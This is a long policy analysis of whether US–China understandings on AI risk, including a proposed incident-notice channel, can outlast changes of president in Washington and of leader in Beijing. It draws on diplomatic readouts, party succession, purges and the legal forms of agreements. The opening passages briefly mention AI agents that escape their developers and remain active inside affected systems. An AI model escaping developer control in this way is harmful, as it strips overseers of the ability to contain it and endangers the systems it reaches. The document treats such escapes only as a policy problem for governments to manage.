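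A federal law requiring developers to report escaped agents would do the most to make the American side of the channel independent of any one president. It would stay in force until Congress repealed it, and officials would receive the reports whether or not the White House was interested in talking to Beijing. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who expects little more in the short term than a conversation about risk, told VOA that this conversation should include what each country can do within its own system. Companies would have reason to resist a duty that exposed their failures to regulators and possibly to a rival government. Even with the law in place, a president who distrusted the channel could decline to pass the reports on to Beijing.

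Triolo said the channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The easiest protection is a short written list of what a notice contains. It could include the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agent is still active and a contact for questions, but leave out the model's design and the test that went wrong. Details of the software flaw might have to wait until the American company had fixed it, even though the hospital would want them sooner.

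Such a list would also protect the channel in Washington, where Trump himself does not want to share America's technological lead with China. A successor could defend a channel that passes on warnings about break-ins much more easily than one that members of Congress suspected of passing on technology. If officials had already used the channel to settle a real accident, they could show the new president what it was for. The president would have good reason to close it if a notice had leaked or if Beijing had used one to exploit a weakness in American systems.

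## How Beijing holds new US presidents to earlier agreements

Beijing will probably press whoever becomes US president in January 2029 to honor agreements made by earlier presidents. Chinese diplomats routinely announce that the two countries' leaders have reached a consensus, write it into their own readout, repeat it in later meetings, and ask American officials to implement it. If Washington acts differently, they accuse it of breaking its word.

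Official English texts translate the Chinese term *gongshi* as "consensus" or "common understandings". Chinese officials use it both for wording that the two governments negotiated and for remarks that only Beijing wrote down. An American remark can therefore become a consensus without any American approving the text.

### The routine in January 2025

Xi and Trump spoke by phone on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The Chinese readout and Trump's social media post both described a friendly conversation but differed in details, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Xi and Trump Speak Via Phone*. A week later Wang Yi called the new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and said that the two leaders had reached "a series of common understandings" during the 17 January call and that their teams needed to implement them, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang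 Yi Has a Phone Call with U.S. Secretary of State* (2025).

In the American account of the Wang–Rubio call, Rubio stressed US commitments to allies and expressed "serious concern" about Chinese coercion against Taiwan and in the South China Sea, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rubio holds phone call with China's Wang Yi* (2025). The Chinese account omits both points.

Wang's tone hardened when relations worsened. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, in September 2025 he told Rubio to follow through on the leaders' understandings "without compromise" and complained about recent American statements and actions. In October, as trade tensions eased, he said relations could improve as long as both sides "fully implement" those understandings.

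On most subjects, Beijing started again with Trump's own words. In the January call, Wang held the United States to earlier presidents' commitments only on Taiwan. The table shows what has become of the main formulas Beijing has tried to carry forward.

| Formula | Who introduced it | Did Washington repeat it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three joint communiqués, 1972–1982 | Both governments, in negotiated texts | Yes, and its one-China policy still refers to them | The texts survive, but the two sides dispute what they require |
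| "New model of major-country relations", 2013 | Xi | Obama at first; Tillerson used its component phrases in 2017 | Obama's officials dropped it, and Trump's did not keep it up |
| Biden's "five noes", from 2021 | Beijing, as a record of Biden's words | Some items separately, but not as a list of promises | Trump's officials still make the statement on Taiwan independence |
| "San Francisco vision", 2023 | Xi | Apparently not | Beijing announced a different "new vision" with Trump in 2026 |
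| "Constructive relationship of strategic stability", 2026 | Xi | Yes, adding "fairness and reciprocity" | Beijing took up the American addition and put "respect" before it |

### The three communiqués

The three joint communiqués have lasted longest. The first came out of Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972, the second established diplomatic relations under Jimmy Carter in 1979, and the third, under Ronald Reagan in 1982, dealt with American arms sales to Taiwan. Both governments agreed on the wording of each, so American officials cannot dismiss them as only Beijing's account.

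In the January 2025 call, Wang used his strongest language about these texts, saying the United States had made "solemn commitments" in them on the one-China policy and "should not renege on them". He used no such language about anything Biden had agreed to.

The two governments still disagree about what their joint communiqués require. Washington speaks of a one-China "policy", while Beijing prefers "principle" and treats it as the political foundation of the relationship. When Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, in November 2022, Xi asked the United States to "match its words with action" and abide by the communiqués. Biden said afterwards that American policy on Taiwan had not changed at all, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

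Beijing is also selective about continuity, and it benefited when Trump did not feel bound by a promise Reagan had made to Taiwan. In 1982 Reagan assured Taiwan's leaders that Washington would not discuss arms sales to the island with Beijing. Trump discussed them with Xi in May 2026 and asked reporters whether he should have refused because of "an agreement that was signed in 1982", as Davenport reports. He was holding back an arms package worth $12 billion to $14 billion and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Rubio insisted that policy on Taiwan was unchanged.

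### The "new model" and Tillerson's visit

China first proposed a new type of relationship between major countries in 2012, and Xi put it formally to Barack Obama in June 2013 at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Its three parts were no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and "win-win" cooperation. Obama repeated the phrase at the summit, according to *What Just Happened in Beijing?* from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. His officials backed away from it once China's foreign minister explained what it meant.

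The obstacle was the proposal's call for "mutual respect", which Asia Times (2017) summarized as including respect for each other's "core interests". China's core interests had historically included Tibet, Taiwan and Xinjiang, and the Wilson Center recalls American fears that the list was growing to cover much of the western Pacific, where the United States also had interests. Beijing saw the American retreat differently, and China Daily's *Proposal for new type of power relations still a win-win proposition* (2017) accused the Obama administration of a "major distortion" for treating the proposal as a way to silence American criticism.

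Chinese officials kept using the slogan for years, though Xi seemed to have dropped it by 2016. Rex Tillerson, Trump's first secretary of state, came to Beijing on 18 March 2017. In *Remarks Before His Meeting With Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi*, Tillerson (2017) praised a relationship built on "non-confrontation, no conflict, mutual respect" and a search for win-win solutions. He said much the same after the meeting (*Rex Tillerson and Wang Yi, Remarks after meeting, March 18, 2017*). He claimed that these ideas had guided the relationship since it opened more than 40 years earlier, although the formula was about five years old.

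Tillerson did not use the label "new model" or mention core interests in either statement. Four days later, however, Chinese spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that the two countries had "reached consensus" on developing ties in this spirit, according to a Xinhua item (2017) that survives as a copy on a blog.

It is uncertain how the words got into Tillerson's remarks. The Wilson Center guessed that Chinese officials had suggested them to reassure Xi before his first summit with Trump that April, and that the administration, which had no China policy yet, had used them as a placeholder. The Center warned Xi not to rely on the words. That December, the administration's National Security Strategy called China a "revisionist" power, and the following year Trump began a trade war with China.

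### What Biden is supposed to have promised

After Biden and Xi met by video in November 2021, Chinese state media quoted Biden as saying that the United States did not seek to change China's political system or to oppose China by strengthening alliances, did not support independence for Taiwan, and had no intention of entering a conflict. By September 2022, Wang was also quoting Biden as saying that Washington did not want a new cold war. VOA's *Did Biden Make a Series of Promises to Xi?* recounts that Beijing named the list the "four no's and one no-intention".

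The Chinese readout from Bali extended the list again, adding denials that Washington sought to decouple from China, halt its economic development or contain it. It also said Xi took the "five-noes" statement very seriously. The White House readout mentioned none of these assurances, according to The National Interest's *The Joe Biden-Xi Jinping Summit*.

In June 2023 Xi asked Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, to keep to the consensus from Bali. Xinhua quoted Blinken as replying that the United States "will abide by the promises made by President Biden". When VOA asked the State Department to confirm the quotation, the department referred VOA to Blinken's public interviews and remarks, in which he mentioned no promises.

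The wording of a readout can affect whether a president appears to have renewed earlier assurances. Beijing's first Chinese-language readout of the Woodside summit referred to the assurances only as something Biden had given at Bali the year before. In the English version that followed, Biden "reaffirmed the five commitments he made in Bali". The National Interest could not explain the difference, and the White House again left the assurances out of its readout.

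Biden probably did say something close to this. Gupta treats the assurances as real and reports that Xi gave some in return, including that China had no plan to unseat the United States. Blinken had said publicly in May 2022 that Washington did not seek to transform China's political system. The dispute is over whether Biden made a promise or only a statement. Wei Jingsheng, an exiled Chinese dissident, told VOA that a "promise", unlike a statement, implies an obligation and a pact between two parties. Beijing presented Biden's statements as promises, and the White House avoided a public argument by not listing them. The National Interest thought the White House was also avoiding trouble with critics in Congress.

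One item on Beijing's list, that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", outlasted Biden's presidency. According to Chinese accounts, Rubio repeated it in January 2025 and Trump did so in November 2026. This was already long-standing American policy, so Beijing's list did little to preserve it.

### The San Francisco vision

At Woodside, Xi also proposed that the two sides "should assume a new vision" with five pillars, among them managing disagreements and sharing the responsibilities of major countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By the end of the same document, the ministry calls this "the new vision agreed on at San Francisco", although nothing in between records Biden agreeing to it.

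Wang was more careful in places. He told reporters that the presidents had "embraced" a San Francisco vision, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023). But he mentioned the vision when they asked what Xi had said, and not when they asked what the two sides had agreed. American officials do not appear to have adopted the phrase "San Francisco vision".

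Wang's second answer did include seven principles that were more plausibly shared, such as keeping lines of communication open and "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship". The White House published nearly identical wording, and the idea of managing competition is American. At Woodside, the leaders only acknowledged that their teams had discussed principles. A year later in Lima, by Beijing's account, they "reiterated the seven-point common understandings". Repetition can therefore also turn a real overlap into a firmer claim of agreement, in this case one that includes American ideas.

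Before Biden left office, Beijing tried to present all this as one structure. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) describes the relationship as a mansion and lists its parts, all of which came from Xi. The dome is the three principles he proposed in 2021, the foundation is the four red lines he set out at Bali, and the pillars are the five from Woodside. Xi said he was ready to keep building with Biden "and his successor".

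The successor did not move in. Wang's first call with Rubio included the three principles from 2021 but not the vision or its pillars.

### Strategic stability

In Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi said he and Trump had agreed on "a new vision" of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" to guide relations "over the next three years and beyond", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Trump's term ends two years and eight months after that meeting, so Xi was already addressing the next president. He said "strategic stability" meant mainly cooperation, with competition within proper limits, manageable differences and "expectable peace".

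This time Washington adopted Beijing's wording. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit used Beijing's term in reporting that Trump had "reached consensus" with Xi, and it said both presidents had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) also concluded that the United States had endorsed the concept.

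The two governments mean different things by "strategic stability". In Washington, it usually refers to reducing the risk of war between rival powers. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) shows that Wang's explanation was much broader, tying the phrase to the three communiqués, each side's path of development and China's core interests. Xi's account included a warning that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, but the White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

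Six months later in Shenzhen, Xi said the relationship had gained new meaning "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", Xinhua reported. Beijing had accepted the American terms "fairness" and "reciprocity" and added "respect" before them. "Respect" is close to the term that put Obama's officials off the new model, and Washington has not published it as part of this formula. A future administration that repeats the Chinese version could unintentionally accept more than Trump's did.

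### The missing AI agreements

Beijing could have used both AI understandings in the same way. In 2023 Wang listed the government talks among the results of Woodside. The Chinese overview of Lima put the pledge on nuclear weapons under "common understandings" and also included the need to deal with AI risks, make AI safer and develop military AI prudently. Beijing's main readout of Lima left these points out, but the ministry published them in English the day after the meeting.

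Beijing does not seem to have held the Trump administration to the AI understandings from Woodside and Lima. Neither summit appears in the foreign ministry's accounts of Wang's first call with Rubio and the Beijing talks in May 2026, or in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, and the ministry's two accounts do not mention AI. Chinese diplomats may have raised the understandings in other briefings since January 2025. But Beijing would be expected to use a first call with a new secretary of state to list the earlier agreements it wanted carried over, and Wang did raise the communiqués. In September 2026 Beijing also presented the AI dialogue as new.

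A likely reason is that Beijing uses the routine to hold Washington to American concessions. The communiqués and the "five noes" are about what the United States will or won't do, above all on Taiwan. Washington had asked for the human-control pledge, so Beijing had little to hold it to. The promised talks mattered more to Beijing, but it may have thought that reminding Trump they were Biden's idea was a poor way to revive them.

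Washington could use the same method. The pledge is on the Chinese ministry's website, in English, in a category that Beijing treats as binding in good faith. An American official could quote it to a Chinese counterpart who seemed to be moving away from it. Nothing suggests that Trump's officials have tried this.

The record suggests that AI commitments will survive the next change of president only if Beijing wants something from them or if they become part of whatever new consensus it seeks with the next president. They could be written into the action plan promised in Shenzhen, though the ministry gave no details or timetable for it.

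### Two complaints

American critics object that these phrases give Beijing something real in return for a pleasant atmosphere. ChinaFile's *Does Tillerson's Asia Visit Signal a New Era* quotes a Washington Post headline saying that Tillerson had appeared to hand Beijing "a Diplomatic Victory" when he used Xi's words. After Shenzhen, analysts made a similar argument in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that China had gained "additional strategic space", including on Taiwan and technology, and the United States nothing strategic. China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026, but it had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and its rare-earth exports were still far below earlier levels.

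The objection is strongest on Taiwan, where Trump said his decision on the arms package "depends on China". It is weaker on technology, since the new American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day he met Xi. The exchange can also favour Washington. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said that at Woodside the administration had "traded high-profile symbolism for practical commitments on the part of the Chinese", which he called "a pretty good deal", according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden summit hit pause on troubled US-China relations*. Agreeing to Beijing's wording does Washington little harm unless US officials start to act on Beijing's definition of it.

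Beijing complains that American commitments don't last. Xi told Biden at Woodside that the two sides should "refrain from flip-flopping", and one of his seven lessons in Lima was to "match words with actions". After the September 2026 summit, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard warned in *Constructive detente, enduring rivalry* that Trump tends to flatter his counterparts and then turn hostile when domestic politics requires it.

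Plenty of evidence supports Beijing's complaint, but only some of it involves a change of president. Obama's officials retreated from the new model while he was still in office. In 2022 Wang accused the Biden administration of playing from "two sets of scores", meaning that officials were not carrying out what their president had said. The complaint also depends on Washington having agreed, which is doubtful for the San Francisco vision and disputed for the "five noes".

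China has not had to meet the standard it sets for new US presidents, because the slogans are Xi's own and he is still in office. Of these formulas, only the communiqués have survived changes of leader in both countries.

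## Leadership change and suspended talks on the Chinese side

Xi has spoken for China at every AI understanding with the United States, so none has yet had to survive a change of leader in Beijing. That may be years away. Under Xi, though, several Chinese officials who dealt with Washington have lost their posts, the AI talks have moved to a different group of agencies, and Beijing has broken off nuclear talks.

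### The 2027 congress and the succession

The Communist Party holds a national congress every five years to elect a Central Committee, which then picks the general secretary. The legislature fills the state posts the following March. The next congress will meet in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Neither of Xi's main posts has a term limit, since the legislature abolished the one on the presidency in 2018.

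Most analysts expect Xi to take a fourth term. The Spanish China specialist Xulio Ríos expects him to stay, barring the unforeseen, but says the lack of a successor does not guarantee that he will, according to EFE's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026). The Spanish news agency also cites Neil Thomas and two colleagues at the Asia Society Policy Institute, who argue that naming an heir would give power to a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully control or predict. The writer Deng Yuwen thinks a recognised successor is unlikely to emerge before the congress, according to Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*.

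A fourth term for Xi would end in 2032. The Diplomat's *China's Political Calendar as a Guide to Leadership Succession* (2025) gives reasons to think he plans to stay until 2035, his target year for "socialist modernization", when he will be 82, the age at which Mao Zedong died. If Xi serves a fourth term, the US president who takes office in January 2029 will probably deal with him for that president's whole term. If he then retires at the 2032 congress, China would change leaders within months of the January 2033 US inauguration, and the AI understandings could lose their sponsors on both sides at once. These dates are projections, and illness could change them at any time.

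Predictions about a successor's policy towards the United States are vaguer. Deccan Herald's *China Leadership* says it is uncertain whether a new leader would keep or soften Xi's hard line, but that loyalty to Xi and his agenda would almost surely be a paramount requirement. That suggests continuity at first, but it is less informative about AI policy, because Xi's agenda includes both guarding against the technology's risks and developing it quickly.

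Ríos names Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as a figure to watch, though he sees no conclusive sign that Xi is grooming him as a successor. Ding also heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the party body that has overseen technology policy since 2023, so he would already be familiar with the subject if he succeeded Xi.

### Ministers and generals since 2023

Turnover below Xi has been heavy. Only he and General Zhang Shengmin remain active on the Central Military Commission, which had seven members in 2022. The party has expelled about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members, according to an estimate by Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore in The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*. Several of the removed officials had been points of contact for Washington.

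| Official | Contact with the United States | Fall | The contact afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin Gang, foreign minister | Agreed in June 2023 to visit Washington | July 2023 | Wang Yi took back the post and went to Washington in October 2023 |
| Li Shangfu, defence minister | Declined to meet Austin in June 2023 while under US sanctions | October 2023 | Dong Jun, named that December, spoke to Austin in April 2024 |
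| Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff | Spoke to the top US officer in December 2023, reopening that line | Under investigation from January 2026 | Unclear |
| Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the military commission | Met Sullivan in Beijing in August 2024 | Under investigation from January 2026 | Unclear |
| Liu Jianchao, head of the party's international department | Toured the United States in January 2024 | Expulsion endorsed in October 2026 | His successor, Liu Haixing, took part in a US–China political dialogue in November 2026 |

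Li's case shows most clearly that removing an official can delay carrying out an agreement without preventing the agreement itself. Xi agreed at Woodside to restore high-level military contacts three weeks after Li's dismissal, when China had no defence minister. The two defence chiefs then did not speak for another five months.

Liu Jianchao's removal seems to have done less damage. News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes a dialogue in Beijing on 12 November that drew representatives of American political parties and business, and of Chinese agencies and think tanks. Liu Haixing spoke there about building a relationship of strategic stability, the formula Xi and Trump had agreed on.

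China's nuclear forces also changed leaders. Xi replaced the commander of the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, in July 2023, and the party expelled the replacement, Wang Houbin, in October 2025. No published evidence connects either removal with the Lima pledge. But the pledge concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the party's top leaders would make, and the Central Military Commission, which would carry out that decision, now consists of Xi and one general.

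The dates of these removals are documented, but their effect on policy is largely inferred. It is reasonable to think that contacts resumed because Xi wanted them, since the people handling them kept changing. His control still has limits. EFE reports that in a speech published in October 2026, Xi complained that officials failed to apply some directives or applied them wrongly, and that some proclaimed loyalty while acting on their own. Those same officials would have to implement whatever the two heads of state agree on, as Beijing claims they will. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution warn that the purges could leave Xi more isolated.

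### Which agencies hold the AI file

Several Chinese ministries share responsibility for AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration writes many of the rules for companies, the industry ministry handles industrial policy and standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans AI's use across the economy. The 2023 reorganisation weakened the Ministry of Science and Technology by moving some of its work to other ministries, including industry and agriculture, though it now also serves as the office of the new party commission that Ding heads. The ministry still led the delegation to Britain's AI summit that November, but the foreign ministry led at the later Geneva talks.

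The larger change came in 2026, when the talks moved to economic officials. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side at trade talks in New York on 20 September, where the two teams also discussed AI. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry, which was not part of the Geneva delegation, called this the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultations. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan, had instead described a resumption of talks.

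It is mostly unknown whether the Chinese officials who attended the Geneva talks are still involved. The White House listed six Chinese bodies there but named no Chinese officials, and Beijing named only the delegation's leader, Yang Tao. Published accounts of the September talks do not mention him. There is more continuity at a higher level. Wang Yi was still director of the party's central foreign affairs office, one of the six bodies, when he met American visitors on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026). The industry ministry, however, has lost two ministers since Geneva. Jin Zhuanglong lost his post in April 2025, and his successor, Li Lecheng, left to run Anhui province two days before the White House announced the SI Dialogue.

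Wang continued to press the foreign ministry's old agenda in October 2026, when he called on the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Kratsios had ruled out that agenda a month earlier. The trade officials who now run the talks may find it easier to leave aside than the foreign ministry does, though no published document describes how the two groups divide the work.

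Chinese agencies also disagree about how far to depend on American technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes "security hawks" who want American chips only as a stopgap, and "development boosters" whose companies need the computing power. She suggested watching H200 deliveries to see which camp was winning. She also writes that Chinese officials at first treated the abilities of Mythos, the Anthropic model that revived the talks, as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. Beijing then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom networks exposed. If Lee is right, Chinese support for the talks rests on a fear that a new leader would probably share.

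The SI Dialogue could lose both its leaders within a year of each other, even if Xi stays in power. He Lifeng will be 72 at the 2027 party congress. By custom, officials aged 68 or over retire then, though Xi has made exceptions for himself and for allies, including Wang. If He follows the custom, he would probably give up his government post in March 2028. Bessent will probably leave by January 2029.

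### After Mao

The hardest test of a US–China understanding under a new Chinese leader came in 1976. Nixon and Mao had opened relations four years earlier, but the two countries did not yet have full diplomatic ties. Premier Zhou Enlai, who had managed the opening, died in January, and Mao died on 9 September. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested the radical faction around Mao's widow. That December the party removed the foreign minister, Qiao Guanhua, who had negotiated the text of Nixon's visit with Henry Kissinger.

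The policy survived all of this. Deng Xiaoping, whom the radicals had helped bring down, returned to office in 1977 and pressed for full diplomatic relations with the United States, which began on 1 January 1979. By then the US presidency had also passed from Nixon to Gerald Ford to Jimmy Carter.

Three things helped, though it is hard to say which mattered most. Both governments feared the Soviet Union, which had fought China on their border in 1969. They had a joint text from 1972 and, from 1973, a liaison office in each other's capital, with staff who stayed through the upheaval. Deng had also dealt personally with Kissinger and Ford before he was removed from power, so the new leadership included someone who knew the issues.

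The shared alarm over powerful models gives the AI understandings something like the first of these, and they would perhaps have the third if Ding or another official familiar with AI takes over. They have no equivalent of the liaison offices. The opening was also at serious risk in 1976, and might have fared much worse had the radicals won. Later successions were calmer. The maritime talks between the two militaries, which began in 1998 under Jiang Zemin, continued when Hu Jintao took over in 2002 and when Xi did in 2012.

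### Suspensions under the same leader

Beijing has usually interrupted contacts with Washington between leadership changes rather than during them, most often over Taiwan. In January 2010, Hu's government suspended military exchanges after Washington announced $6.4 billion in arms sales to the island. Xi's government took similar steps in 2022 after Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in 2024 it stopped the nuclear talks.

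The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on nuclear arms control in almost five years on 6 November 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that China had decided to "hold off" discussing a new round because of continued American arms sales to Taiwan. He said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", as DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reported, and put full responsibility on Washington. He also said China was ready to keep communicating on arms control on the basis of mutual respect, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024).

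Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. Xinhua's *China: US responsible for breakdown in arms control consultations* (2024) shows that Lin was answering a question about American accusations that China was refusing to engage. Liang wrote in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024) that Beijing had "confirmed" rejecting an American offer of further talks. So the talks seem to have already stalled when Beijing gave its explanation. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, suggested in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (2024) that disappointing results in official and unofficial meetings may also have played a part.

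Beijing's suspension of the talks did not spread to AI. Six weeks later Wang was discussing a second round of AI talks with Sullivan, and in November Xi agreed in Lima to the human-control pledge, which covered the same subject as the suspended meetings.

China still attaches the same sort of condition to nuclear talks under a different US president. On 15 October 2026, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, China's embassy in Washington said arms control consultations were possible if the United States created the conditions, above all by respecting Beijing's key interests. The same month, China's foreign ministry said it would be neither fair nor reasonable to bring China into disarmament talks, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*, which cites estimates of about 620 Chinese warheads, compared with 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian ones.

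Contacts still continued out of public view. American and Chinese officials had discussed China's arsenal on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The Americans wanted China to respond to their suspicions that it had conducted secret nuclear tests, which Beijing denies, and to give advance notice of missile launches.

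Suspended cooperation can also return without a change of leader. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled three military channels and suspended work in five other fields, including climate, counternarcotics and the return of illegal migrants. Counternarcotics cooperation resumed fifteen months later at Woodside. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi praised the results of cooperation on drugs and migrants, according to Xinhua.

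Beijing placed the SI Dialogue under the trade consultations, the one major channel it left alone during the 2022 crisis. That may be the dialogue's best protection on the Chinese side, but this is an inference from a single episode and could soon be tested. Trump is still holding back the arms package for Taiwan, and in Shenzhen Xi told him to "do the right thing" on the island and avoid major disruptions to relations. If Trump approves the sale, Beijing will have to decide whether to treat the AI talks like trade negotiations or like military contacts, which it has repeatedly cut off. The more time officials spend on military AI, the more likely Beijing is to treat the talks as military contacts.

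## Legal form and the survival of agreements

Beijing can suspend contacts with Washington whatever their legal form, as it did in 2022 with maritime talks that rested on a signed agreement. In the United States, the form determines who must approve a commitment, who keeps a copy and what a new president must do to end it. The understandings reached at Woodside and Lima took the weakest form available. A stronger form might have made them more durable, but this is hard to show, because governments may save their strongest forms for deals they expect to keep.

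### How a president makes and leaves a deal

The US Constitution describes one way to make an international agreement, in which the president negotiates a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present consent to it, and the president ratifies it. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) explains that presidents now use other routes far more often. A president can make a binding executive agreement if Congress authorises or approves it by ordinary majorities, if an earlier treaty allows it, or if the president's own constitutional powers cover the subject. Most scholars confine that last basis to a few matters, such as recognising governments and settling claims. International law treats all of these agreements as treaties, so each creates a duty to comply.

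Non-binding instruments create no legal duty to comply, and the executive branch claims it can make them on almost any subject without Congress. They range from texts with numbered articles and termination clauses, like a contract, to joint statements issued after a meeting. An understanding recorded only in separate readouts, one from each government, is weaker still.

| Form | Who must approve it | How a president leaves it | US–China example |
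|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Gives notice under the treaty's terms | Consular convention, signed in 1980 |
| Executive agreement | Congress, by simple majorities; nobody, if an earlier treaty or the president's own powers suffice | Gives notice or lets the term run out | Science and technology agreement, signed in 1979 |
| Non-binding instrument | Nobody outside the executive branch | Announces a change or stops acting on it | Shanghai Communiqué, 1972 |
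| Readouts | Nobody; each government writes its own | Stops mentioning it | Human-control pledge, Lima, 2024 |

A treaty is easier to leave than to make. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter gave the required one year's notice to end the US defence treaty with Taiwan, as part of recognising Beijing. Senators sued him, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had needed their consent. Scholars disagree about whether a president can leave an executive agreement approved by Congress just as easily. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) cites a study that found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a random sample from the UN's treaty collection. A president can use such a clause whatever the agreement's legal form.

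In the early twentieth century, some presidents defended agreements they had made alone by arguing that their successors need not keep them. William Howard Taft, then Theodore Roosevelt's secretary of war, called an agreement on the Panama Canal "revocable at will". The agreement outlasted Roosevelt because later administrations kept observing it. The legal scholar Quincy Wright suggested in 1922 that some such agreements might bind only the president who made them, but added that this limit often did not apply in practice. The Lima pledge has roughly the status that Wright described, and its survival also depends on later administrations choosing to observe it.

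Two governments can also disagree about whether they are bound. The United States considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In 2019 the State Department told a senator that a migration agreement with Mexico was binding, but a US government lawyer later reported that Mexico considered it non-binding. To avoid this confusion, the department advises negotiators to write "should" or "intend to" in non-binding texts instead of words like "shall" and "agree". In September 2026 the White House wrote that the United States and China had "agreed to establish" the incident channel. That verb is not enough to make the channel a binding agreement, since under US practice that depends on what the parties intended, and neither government has published a signed text or a date of entry into force.

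### What presidents must report to Congress

The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to report its binding agreements to Congress, but not its non-binding ones. Congress amended the act in December 2022, and the change took effect on 19 September 2023, eight weeks before the Woodside summit. The State Department must now report and publish a non-binding instrument if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy. It must also do so if the chair or the senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks in writing.

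The new duty probably does not cover the Lima pledge, which consists of two readouts rather than a signed instrument. A joint position with China on nuclear weapons could well count as significant, but the act covers an "instrument", which it does not define. Bradley and colleagues think the word probably means a formal non-binding agreement, and they note that the act elsewhere refers to instruments "signed, concluded, or otherwise finalized".

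The answer for Lima might be different if officials had first agreed on the matching English sentence in a separate document. Barack Obama and Xi announced their 2015 understanding on cybersecurity in a White House fact sheet and a Chinese readout. Bradley and colleagues believe that both announcements were based on an agreement, probably a formal non-binding one, that was still undisclosed in 2023. No such document for Lima is public.

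Congress also exempted any non-binding instrument that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies sign or carry out under their own powers. A written request from a committee leader does not appear to override this exemption. The exemption is large, since the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when the three scholars sued for records, more than they had found in the rest of the government for the same period. A detailed text on AI in missile warning would do more than the Lima sentence, but it could stay hidden if the Pentagon handled it.

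The exemption is less likely to cover the SI Dialogue, which the Treasury leads. If officials write terms of reference for the dialogue or the incident channel, the State Department will have to decide whether they are significant. Its past judgments suggest it will read that word narrowly. The department's annual digest of developments it considers significant mentioned 112 formal non-binding agreements from 1989 to 2019, while the scholars' database holds more than 2,300 from those years. But the senior Democrat and Republican on each committee can ask for a text the department leaves out, if they know it exists.

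Reporting a commitment to Congress gives members a copy, so they can ask the next administration what became of it, but it does not oblige a new president to keep the commitment.

### Do treaties last longer?

Nyarko's study is the main statistical evidence that legal form matters. He followed 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, using methods from medical research for comparing how long patients survive. He counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from one edition to the next of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of agreements it considers current. Treaties were less likely to drop off the list in any given year than executive agreements approved by Congress. The difference remained after he controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and how divided the government was.

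In an earlier draft, he attributed the difference to the political difficulty of winning over the Senate. A president who does so anyway shows other governments that the promise is serious, so abolishing treaties would remove a way to signal commitment.

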